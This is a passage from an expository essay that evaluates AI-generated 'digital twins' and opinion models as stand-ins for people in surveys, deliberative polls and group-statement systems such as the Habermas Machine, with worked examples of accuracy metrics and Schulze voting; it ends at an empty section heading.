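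The twins' normalized accuracy was 0.85, but they got 69% of the answers right. Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1. If a man agrees with a statement 80% of the times he is asked, more or less at random, he gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always answers "agree" for him is right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.8 / 0.68, or about 1.18.

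The score also counts all errors equally. Suppose a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers when asked again, and her twin matches 70 of the 100, for a normalized accuracy of 0.875. The twin may have missed the 20 answers on which she wavers and 10 that she would give every time, or it may have missed only 10 of the wavering answers and 20 of the settled ones. The score is the same, but in the second case the twin contradicts twice as many of her settled opinions.

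Park and colleagues rewrote the paper in 2026 as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* and repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic. They dropped 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay, because a twin could copy those answers from the transcript. On the remaining 150 questions, the GPT-4o interview twins scored 0.83. The table gives raw scores, with normalized accuracy in brackets for the GSS.

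| Information about the person | GSS matches, GPT-4o | GSS matches, Opus 5.5 | Personality correlation, Opus 5.5 | Games correlation, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Short self-description | 56.2% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.76) | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) | 0.82 | 0.50 |
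| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With Opus 5.5, the demographic twins fall 19 percentage points short of the participants' own consistency on the GSS. Using the interview narrows this gap by 9 points, and using the interview and survey answers together narrows it by 12. These gains from knowing the individual are larger than those in the Debate.org study.

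For personality, the best-informed twins have a normalized score of 1.00, although their correlation in the table is 0.86, against 0.95 for the participants themselves. This is because Park and colleagues calculate the ratio for each person before averaging. When a participant's two sets of answers barely correlate, the denominator is tiny, and a few such people can raise the average considerably. The rewritten paper sensibly puts the raw scores first.

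More information about participants didn't improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Guessing the average choice for everybody gives an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. The interviews contain little that is relevant to the games. Opus 5.5 searched 200 transcripts and found none that stated how the person would play, and it found a basis for inferring this in only 5.5% of cases.

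### The Columbia mega-study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins on a much wider range of questions. It used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues had built by asking 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each about their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. Toubia and colleagues had reported a normalized accuracy of 0.88 for twins made from these answers, but had not compared those twins with ones made from demographics alone.

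For the mega-study, 1,784 of the same people took part in 19 new studies. The researchers preregistered every study, publishing the planned outcome measures and basic analyses in advance. The 164 outcomes included attitudes towards hiring algorithms, intentions to share misinformation and the likelihood of applying for a particular job. Each twin ran on GPT-4.1, with all of the person's earlier answers in its prompt, and got the same new questions as the person.

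Peng and colleagues define accuracy differently from the Stanford team. A twin gets partial credit for a near miss. If $h$ is the person's answer, $t$ the twin's and $R$ the range of the scale, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|t-h|}{R}.$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The second measure is the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which the researchers calculated for each outcome and then averaged.

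| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is easy to reach because the measure gives partial credit. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, a model that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75. The full twins were not significantly more accurate than the demographic ones (p = 0.37). Compared with a model given no information about the person, having more than 500 of the person's answers raised accuracy by only 0.014, or less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

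The personal data made a clearer difference to correlation. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and its average rose from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with everything. But a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Noise in people's answers can't explain a figure this low. Even if people's answers to a question correlated at only 0.5 with their own answers on another day, a perfect measure of their underlying views could still reach √0.5, or about 0.7. Correlations were also lower than average for political outcomes, where twins would have to do well before anyone could trust them to choose policies.

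More personal data can improve the correlation without improving accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Their demographic twins both answer 3, while their full twins answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

### Five distortions

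To find out where the twins went wrong, Peng and colleagues looked for systematic differences from the humans. This part of the study was exploratory, and it produced a list of five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation means that twins stay too close to the model's default answers. Their answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping means that twins rely too heavily on demographics. Converted to a seven-point scale, a full twin was on average 0.8 points from the demographic twin of the same person and 1.5 points from the person.
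- Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. They did better for people with higher incomes, for example.
- Ideological bias means that the answers lean in a particular direction. Twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they stood for.
- Hyper-rationality means that twins answer as if they were better informed and more logical than people are. On questions with objectively correct answers, they tended to display perfect knowledge.

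The last of these depends on how well known the test is. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but none in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included the classic result. If so, the twins reproduced the published finding rather than the participants' own behavior.

### The same twins, two correlations

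The Stanford personality correlation of 0.83 and the Columbia average of 0.197 measure different things. Park and colleagues take one person at a time and check whether the twin's answers rise and fall across questions (or traits, or games) as that person's do. Peng and colleagues check, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers also have twins who gave higher answers.

Suppose four residents rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each cell shows the resident's answer and then the twin's.

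| Resident | "Buses should run on time" | "Keep the bus lane" | "Close the library" | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7, 7 | 5, 5 | 2, 1 | 1.00 |
| Bill | 7, 6 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0.99 |
| Carla | 6, 7 | 5, 4 | 1, 2 | 0.90 |
| Dev | 6, 6 | 4, 5 | 2, 2 | 0.96 |
| Correlation across people | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The high correlations in the right-hand column make every twin seem to follow its resident closely, but they come from differences between the statements. Everybody wants punctual buses and nobody wants to close the library, so any sensible guess will be high for the first and low for the second. Within each statement's column, the twins contain no information about which residents agree more than others. On the bus lane, for example, Ana and Carla are more favourable than Bill and Dev, but the twins predict that Ana and Dev are the more favourable pair. These twins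 still have a partial-credit accuracy of 0.92.

The constant forecast of 0.8 for everyone had the same weakness. Which correlation matters depends on the purpose. If Carla wants her own priorities listed in roughly the right order, the correlation across questions matters. The correlation across people matters for identifying which residents would keep the bus lane, and for counting them without bias between groups.

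Real data show the same pattern as the table. In the rewritten Stanford paper, the demographic twins reached a correlation of 0.73 on personality. Their average error on the five-point scale was 0.65, exactly what a model would get by giving every participant the sample average. Most of that 0.73 therefore probably reflects what people have in common, such as rating themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both kinds of correlation for the same twins. On 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500, the within-person correlations were medium to large, while most single-item correlations were below 0.30. For about half of the tasks, the single-item correlations were no higher than random answers could produce.

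This explains how 0.83 and 0.197 can both be correct, but the results still differ on how much personal data helps. On the GSS, personal data raised the share of exact matches by 9 to 12 points over demographics, whereas in the mega-study it made almost no difference to accuracy. Exact matching is a stricter measure, and that may explain part of the difference. The rest must come from the data, the questions or the models.

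### Richer data, or more closely related data

Interviews gave twins almost no advantage over survey answers when the survey twins could use answers to related questions, though defenders of twins can argue that two hours of someone's own words should contain more of the person than questionnaires do. In the 2024 paper, interview twins scored 0.85 and survey twins 0.76, but that comparison excluded every survey answer from the same category as the question being predicted. The rewritten paper excluded only the answers to the questions being predicted, and the scores were 69.4% with the interview and 69.3% with the survey.

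So the format matters less than whether the person has already talked about something close to the question. By Opus 5.5's count, the interview states the answer to 10.5% of a participant's GSS questions, and states or implies the answer to 41%. For example, a participant who says he has been on disability for 17 years has more or less answered a question about his supervisor at work. The transcripts state or imply the answer to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes. Survey answers were the better source for attitudes, which Park and colleagues attribute to "like predicting like".

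Zhang and Ma found something similar for personality. Twins given only the information most relevant to the Big Five did nearly as well as twins given everything, and sometimes better. Twins given only demographics did clearly worse.

The strongest result for the defenders comes from *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which tested twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel. The panel has interviewed households for 41 years, and its 2023 wave alone has more than 900 questions and answers per respondent. On 183 held-out questions, the best partial-credit accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the Columbia average. These are the top results among 60 combinations of model, prompt and amount of data, so they somewhat overstate the twins' typical performance.

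The 0.590 correlation is across people, so the popularity of particular questions does not explain it. But the held-out questions come from the same panel as the twins' data. The panel covers employment, family, household equipment and the use of time, and many answers in such a survey follow from others. The Columbia researchers deliberately asked about things their participants had never seen. Both results are consistent with twins predicting well when a new question is closely related to one the person has already answered. A city that uses twins to predict opinion on a proposed bus lane nobody has discussed yet is in the same position as the Columbia researchers.

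*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twins could predict later answers in the Dutch LISS panel, which surveys the same households repeatedly. The twins used each respondent's background and answers from before 2023 to predict answers from 2023 onwards. On the panel's regular questions about subjects such as health, work, politics and religion, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no personal information, 50.7% with 34 background facts, and 53.1% with the most relevant earlier answers added. Years of answers therefore added less than three percentage points beyond the background facts. Some respondents will have changed their minds in the meantime, and the study doesn't correct for this, but the same problem will affect any twin used to predict someone's answers next year.

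### Newer models

A newer model improved the digital twins' scores but did not increase the benefit of knowing the individual. Between the two versions of the Stanford paper, switching from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 raised the interview twins' scores on the GSS by 3.9 points and the demographic twins' scores by 4.2. The interview twins' advantage stayed at about 9 points. This counts against the reply that any measured failure will soon be out of date because the technology improves every few months.

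Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the Twin-2K-500 data. The highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232. Jia and colleagues compared recent models from three companies and found that the differences between models were small compared with the differences between questions.

Newer models with richer data reduce the distortions. Park and colleagues checked for them in their own data, using Opus 5.5. Demographic twins agreed with an anonymous default twin on 75% of answers and with the actual person on 61%, as the mega-study would suggest. When the twins were also given the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the default twin on 64% and with the person on 73%. The accuracy gap between political groups shrank from 7.9 points to 5.2, which is about the same as the gap in people's own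 consistency. Across eight measures of distortion, the richer data closed a median of 53.5% of the distance to the human values but eliminated none of the distortions. The twins remained just as hyper-rational in the economic games.

Outside researchers will find it hard to check this fully because the interviews remain closed for privacy reasons, though they can apply for the survey answers. Three of the authors cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. The paper declares these interests and notes that the initial analyses were done before the company was founded and the revisions afterwards.

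### Averages instead of individuals

The most modest defence of digital twins is that they might estimate public opinion well even if they misjudge individuals. Carla's twin may be wrong about Carla, but the errors might cancel out across a thousand twins.

The twins' errors do not cancel out in the mega-study, because they tend to be in the same direction. The average twin answer was 0.352 standard deviations away from the average human answer, and the difference was significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. A random sample of $n$ people typically misses the population average by $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. This equals 0.352 when $n$ is about 8, and Peng and colleagues put the number at roughly 10. Polling hundreds of twins was therefore about as informative as asking ten people, and adding more twins would not have helped.

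In the rewritten Stanford paper, the corresponding distance on the GSS was 0.31 with demographics and 0.16 with interviews and surveys. By the same arithmetic, these are equivalent to asking about 10 and 40 people, respectively. The improvement is useful, but the researchers had to interview more than a thousand people to achieve it, and could have asked those people the question directly. Building the twins is only worthwhile if the same twins answer many questions over the years, which is how Park and colleagues propose to use them.

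Some errors in the totals are much larger. In one of Zhang and Ma's tasks, respondents read about a vaccine and say whether they would refuse it. Around 45% of people typically refuse, often because harm from acting feels worse to them than harm from doing nothing. With five of the models they tested, only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins refused. A health authority that relied on those twins would plan for almost everyone to accept the vaccine.

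Digital twins also overstate how closely people's attitudes follow their political ideology. In the GSS data, the average correlation between the two was 0.26 among people, 0.57 among demographic twins, and 0.38 among the best-informed twins. Conservatives who want more public spending and liberals who oppose gun permits are more common among people than among their twins. Zhang and Ma tested personality questions for metric invariance, which requires each question to be equally strongly related to its trait in twins and in people, and no group of twins passed. Without metric invariance, a relationship between traits or attitudes in the twin data may not exist in people.

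Jia and colleagues make the best case for using twins to predict aggregate results. Personal data improved the twins' aggregate results far more than their predictions of individual answers. The distance between the twins' distribution of answers and the real one fell from 0.530 to 0.306 when the twins were given personal data, where 0 is a perfect match. They recommend using twins to design surveys and test questions early on, to identify which questions will produce stable patterns and which need human respondents.

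But the clusters of respondents with similar answers had almost nothing in common with the clusters of twins. The twins were most accurate on questions where people's answers vary little and for respondents with common patterns of answers. They were least accurate for people with rare patterns, such as the early-shift workers in the Polis example.

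## Deliberative polls and opinions that change with discussion

The scores for vote prediction and digital twins all measure how well a model matches people's quick answers, which may differ from their considered judgments. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people's answers vary over time even when nothing has happened to change their minds. In deliberative polls, answers can also shift substantially in one direction after people receive information and discuss it.

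### Answers that wander

In the late 1950s the political scientist Philip Converse followed a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 out of 20 people took the same side both times, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse concluded in 1964 that much of the electorate has no meaningful beliefs on such questions and picks an answer more or less at random because an interviewer has asked for one.

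If 6 of the 20 have fixed views and the other 14 toss coins, 7 of the 14 will on average land on the same side twice, which makes 13 people who repeat their answer. The result would also be 13 if each of the 20 leans one way and gives that answer 77% of the time, because they would then repeat themselves in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). The difference matters for a proxy because 14 people have no view to represent in the first case, while in the second everyone has a leaning, and the best forecast for each person is a 0.77 probability of giving the answer they lean toward.

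Christopher Achen and others argued, against Converse, that people have stable "true attitudes", which vague questions measure badly. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, were not satisfied with either view. On Achen's account, measurement error would have to make up half or more of the variation in typical answers, and nobody had explained what produced it. In Zaller and Feldman's example from a 1980 panel, about half of the respondents gave the same answer about relations with Russia six months later. Many of the others had moved to or from the middle or "unsure", but 13% of all respondents had switched between favoring cooperation and favoring toughness.

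Zaller and Feldman start from what they call considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue. Their theory has three axioms:

- most people hold opposing considerations on most issues,
- they answer a question by averaging over the considerations that are on their mind at that moment,
- and which ones those are is partly chance, though anything they have thought about recently is more likely to come up.

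One respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. On this theory, the teacher had answered the same question as if it were about two different subjects, without having changed their mind.

The theory also explains why the order of questions matters. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% when the interviewer first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, presumably because that question made people think about fairness. A model trained on the second set of answers would learn an opinion that the questionnaire had helped to produce.

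Interviewers in a 1987 study looked for mixed considerations directly by asking people to talk through three policy questions. About three quarters of those who talked before answering showed some conflict or ambivalence, though the interviewers had prompted them with each side of the question in turn, which may have encouraged this. Among people who only explained their answer afterwards, the share was between 36% and 48%. Zaller later accepted that the fuller version of his model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape. But if the theory is even roughly right, each answer in a dataset is one draw from a mixture of considerations, and a better test of a model would be whether it gets the mixture right.

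### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and the information to consider it properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

1. The organizers recruit a stratified random sample of the population and, whenever possible, a control group.
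2. Both groups answer a survey before they have seen any material.
3. The deliberators receive a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee of people with different views has checked it for accuracy and balance.
4. The deliberators meet, usually for a long weekend, in small groups to which the organizers have assigned them at random. Trained moderators take each group through the competing arguments and keep their own views to themselves.
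5. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
6. The deliberators answer the survey again, in confidence. So does the control group, which has had neither the briefing nor the discussions.

A deliberative poll yields each person's private answers to the same question before and after deliberation, because participants don't vote by a show of hands and the groups don't have to reach agreement. A citizens' assembly, by contrast, has to produce a joint recommendation.

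### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The control group had 844 people. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, Democrats and Republicans began far apart, with many people at opposite ends of the scale. The table gives average ratings before and after the discussions for six of the 26.

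| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 5.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| A Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

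Over one weekend, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for the "baby bonds" fell from 62% to 21%. Only about 120 of the deliberators were Republicans, so each of their percentages has a margin of error of eight or nine points, but a drop of 31 points is well outside that. Random changes in people's answers can't explain these shifts either, because they largely cancel out in an average, and the control group's averages hardly moved. On 19 of the 26 proposals, the two parties ended up significantly closer together or on the same side.

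### A perfect match with the first survey

Suppose 100 Republicans divide as those in Dallas did, with 65 in favour of admitting fewer refugees before the weekend and 34 after it. If a model predicted all their first answers correctly, how well would it predict their second answers?

Support has fallen by 31, so at least 31 people have changed their minds, and the model is right about at most 69. It is right about 69 only if nobody moved toward the proposal. For each person who did, one more must have abandoned it, so the model makes two more errors.

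| Forecast | Right on first survey | Right on second survey | Brier score on second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own first answer | 100 | 69 at most | 0.31 at least |
| "Not in favour" for everyone | 35 | 66 | 0.34 |
| A probability of 0.34 for everyone | 35 | 66 | 0.22 |

A forecaster who said "not in favour" for everybody would be right 66 times without knowing anything about the individuals. If just two of the 100 people switched to supporting the proposal, the model with the perfect record would do worse than this forecaster. The model's Brier score (lower is better) is already worse than that of a constant forecast of 0.34.

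Conversely, a model that perfectly predicted what people would say after deliberating would match at most 69 of their first answers. Researchers who tested it on an ordinary survey would think it mediocre, and might well retrain it until it was worse at predicting considered judgments.

### Three things a model could predict

Whether the model in the example has failed depends on what it was meant to predict. One target is today's answer, which the person would give if an interviewer called now. This is the right target for filling gaps in a questionnaire, though the previous question may have affected the answer. Another is the deliberated answer, which the person would give after a briefing, a discussion and some time. It comes closest to considered judgment, but it isn't a fixed fact about the person, because a different briefing or group might have led to a different answer.

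The remaining target is the answer the person would, on reflection, want others to count. Suppose the driver who complained about the bus lane would today reject the statement "Keep the bus lane, provided the buses run on time," but rates it 7 out of 10 after a weekend with bus riders. On Monday, back in traffic, she compares both answers. She may stand by the second, or she may prefer the first because she feels that pleasant company swayed her. She may also think that nobody should count her at all, because she is moving to another city. The ratings in a deliberative poll don't show which of her answers, if any, she would want counted, so finding out requires a further question.

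Participants' later opinions don't settle the question either. Fishkin and colleagues mention that some of the effects of America in One Room dissipated, and PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page, asks students why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". But *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, reports significant differences from the control group in voting intention and actual voting about a year later. Someone who has returned to her old opinion may have forgotten the arguments, or she may have thought about them for another year and found them weak, and her rating would be the same in both cases.

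The political theorist Cristina Lafont has raised a related problem, which *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* discusses. Most people never take part in the poll that is meant to represent them, so if deliberation changes opinions a great deal, many of them will disagree with the result and not feel represented by it. If a model predicted each person's deliberated answer, at least 31 of the 100 Republicans would be recorded by name as supporting a position they reject today, without having heard the arguments that were supposed to convince them.

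### Can deliberation distort opinions?

Discussion can also make opinions worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a "law of group polarization", in which discussion tends to move groups further in the direction they already lean. One cause is the arguments people hear. A group of drivers will mostly produce arguments against the bus lane, so each of them hears new reasons for what they already believed. The other cause is that people compare themselves with those around them and shift to fit in. Adding opponents to the group may not help, because partisans often accept arguments for their own side uncritically and look for flaws in the rest.

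Fishkin and colleagues reply that the deliberative poll has safeguards against each of these. Random assignment, the two-sided briefing and the competing experts expose participants to a wider range of arguments. Confidential questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. And people who expect to explain their reasons to others tend to care more about being accurate.

The results from Dallas support this reply. Participants who began at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Some of that movement is automatic, because people at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so random changes in their answers look like moderation. But this also happens to people at the ends of the scale in the control group, and the deliberators moved significantly more than they did on all 26.

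Framing is harder to rule out. On immigration, opinion shifted markedly towards sympathy for refugees and undocumented people, although the organizers had tried hard to balance the materials and the experts. The better arguments may have been on that side, or the briefing, which also set the agenda for the moderators, may have biased the discussion in a way the committee didn't notice. Comparison with the control group can't distinguish these explanations, because that group never saw the briefing. Two facts count against a simple bias. Several progressive economic proposals lost a lot of support among Democrats the same weekend, and earlier polls that gave some people only the information found little or no change in their opinions. A better test would be to run the same poll with two different briefings, both approved by the committee, and compare the resulting opinions.

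### Simulated deliberation

If deliberation changes people's answers, a model meant to predict their answers after deliberation has to reproduce that change. One approach is to build an agent for each person and let the agents debate. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) compared such debates with a real deliberative poll from 2017 on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. They gave each of 498 agents the age, sex, province, occupation and party of one poll respondent. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides, and debated for three rounds in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

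| | First survey | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |
| Range of all six models | 28.7 to 89.0 | 34.0 to 63.3 | 30.6 to 49.1 |

After the information stage, GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash were close to the panel, but their support for the reactors had fallen while the panel's had risen. After the debates, all six models had a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real result. Every model gave the correct outcome when asked directly, so ignorance of it does not explain the error. Using a fictional name for the plant made hardly any difference.

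Jang and colleagues also ran a control called the sealed monologue, in which each agent sees only its own earlier statements. In separate debates on Korean policy questions, between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides over three rounds. When the researchers sealed the agents off from one another, the groups reached nearly the same final positions in five of the six models, so something other than persuasion was causing much of the change. On the reactor question, between 81% and 93% of agents switched when the researchers presented a counter-argument as the agent's own previous statement. An argument from a fellow participant moved fewer agents than one with no named source.

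The test put the agents at a disadvantage. They had only five facts about each person, while a good digital twin has a long interview, and they had three rounds of text instead of a three-day session with experts. The measure also leaves out the undecided, so it could look stable even if many of them made up their minds. Better-informed agents might do better, but they would still have to pass the sealed-monologue control before anyone could call the result deliberation.

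Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, asks whether agents reason together as people do. For every pair of participants $i$ and $j$, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) compares how similarly they rate the considerations, $\rho(C_i, C_j)$, with how similarly they rank the policy options, $\rho(P_i, P_j)$:

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{i<j}\left|\rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j)\right|$$

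Here $\rho$ is a rank correlation and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. The index measures how consistently people's agreement about policies matches their agreement about reasons, so a high score doesn't require consensus. Two people who disagree about both keep the score high, while two who share most of their reasons but want opposite policies lower it.

In twelve human citizens' assemblies, the index rose by 0.099 on average. In groups of five agents discussing the same topics, it rose by 0.029 when their prompt spelled out deliberative norms, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.076. The agents' views were about a third as diverse as the humans' at the start and moved slightly further apart, while the humans' views converged. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on real participants. This made their views more diverse than the humans', but the index did not improve.

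Replacing only the fellow participants with a language model, while people still give their own opinions, works better. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans rate proposals before and after a chat with one of six language models. The proposals came from a pool of 65 used in four earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room. Most participants discussed the proposals, while a control group talked about travel. Among those who discussed the proposals, the average shift on each one had a statistically significant positive association with the shift in the original poll. There was no such association in the control group. Ten minutes with a chatbot may therefore indicate which proposals would gain or lose support in a deliberative poll. But the spread of opinions widened slightly after the chats, whereas it had narrowed in the polls, and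 the gap between the parties didn't shrink.

### Predicting who will change

All of these results are about averages or groups. Jang and colleagues could not have tested individual predictions, because the Korean committee released personal records only for the first survey. Other studies of real discussions come a little closer to such a test. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links what people said in each room to the room's overall shift in opinion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured how far each individual moved, but did not predict it. The average movement was between 0.73 and 0.79 points in each of its three experimental conditions.

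*Capturing Opinion Shifts in Deliberative Discourse through Frequency-based Quantum deep learning methods* (2025) does attempt to model individual change, using matched answers from students before and after they received new information. But some of the students are synthetic, so a model trained on their answers may learn how a text generator simulates people changing their minds. None of these studies shows that a model can predict which real people will change their opinion in a deliberation, and in which direction.

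A fair test would need each person's answers from before and after discussion, which polls like America in One Room collect, and a simple rule to compare the model's accuracy against. One such rule takes a person's first rating and adds the average change among members of their party. Republicans' ratings on admitting fewer refugees fell by 2.3 on average, so the forecast for a Republican who began at 8 would be 5.7.

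The control group also gives an idea of how much of the movement no model could predict, because it shows how much people's answers change without any deliberation. It can't show how the weekend affected a particular participant, because nobody can observe what she would have answered that Sunday if she had stayed at home.

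## Choosing group statements by predicted agreement

In a deliberative poll, the organizers write the proposals and the participants only rate them. A group that wants to agree on its own text needs someone to write it, and it cannot ask every member about every possible wording. Some systems use endorsement prediction instead. A language model writes many candidate statements, and an opinion model predicts how each member would judge them. A voting rule then picks a winner from the predictions, so the predictions determine which texts people get to read.

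### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the best-known of these systems, which they built at Google DeepMind. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Small groups of British adults, usually five at a time, used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, the procedure took about 15 minutes:

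1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters turns the opinions into 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combines the predicted rankings and picks one winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners.
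5. The participants read the four statements, rate how strongly they agree with each, and rank them. The Schulze method picks a winner again, this time from real rankings.
6. The participants write critiques of that statement, and the system uses them to produce revised statements in the same way.
7. The participants rate and rank the revised statements, then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

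Participants make the final choice, but only among the statements selected using the predictions. The four elections have 16 candidates each, and participants see only four of the 64. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* describes the machine as inferring a "will matrix" instead of asking people to fill it in. Konya and colleagues imagined this matrix as a table of everyone's preferences.

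The smaller model learned from the rankings of earlier participants. It gives each candidate statement a score, based on what the person has written, and training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices between pairs of statements. The standard formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r_i(s)$ is the score of statement $s$ for person $i$, the probability that this person prefers $s$ to another statement $t$ is

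$$P_i(s \succ t) = \frac{e^{r_i(s)}}{e^{r_i(s)} + e^{r_i(t)}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of −3 and −4. The election then uses only the order of the scores, so it depends on which statements a person would like better, not on whether they would agree with any of them. Someone who would reject all 16 candidates still gets a predicted ranking. The ratings in step 5 are important because they give participants their first chance to object to every option.

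### The Schulze method

The Schulze method compares candidates in pairs. Suppose nine residents rank three statements about the bus lane. Under A, the lane stays if the buses run on time. Under B, it stays only at rush hour, and under C, more frequent buses replace it. Four residents rank the statements A, B, C. Three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B.

Six of the nine prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. Every statement loses to another one, so pairwise majorities alone give no winner. The Schulze method resolves this by also counting indirect wins. A path from one statement to another is a chain of pairwise wins, and its strength is the size of the smallest majority in the chain. The path from A to C through B has a strength of 6, the size of A's majority over B. One statement ranks above another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest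 path back.

| Pair | Strongest path | Strongest path back | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A → B: 6 | B → C → A: 5 | A |
| A and C | A → B → C: 6 | C → A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B → C: 7 | C → A → B: 5 | B |

Statement A wins. In effect, the method has disregarded the narrowest of the three majorities, the five who prefer C to A.

Suppose these are predicted rankings, and the model wrongly predicts that one of the four residents who put A first would rank the statements B, C, A. Then A beats B by only 5 to 4, C beats A by 6 to 3, and B wins the election. The residents might like B when they read it, but they would not know that A should have won. In a group of five, each predicted ranking is a fifth of the vote. Repeating the election four times with new candidates gives a statement like A more chances to win, although a model that is wrong about someone's opinion once will probably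 be wrong about it again.

Tessler and colleagues chose the method because it is independent of clones, meaning that very similar candidates don't split the vote. If people voted only for their favourite, five residents who want to keep the lane could divide their votes between two nearly identical statements and lose to four who want it gone. This would happen often, because language models often produce close paraphrases. An earlier version of the system added up predicted scores instead of using rankings. Adding scores requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and it rewards people who exaggerate.

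### Results with real groups

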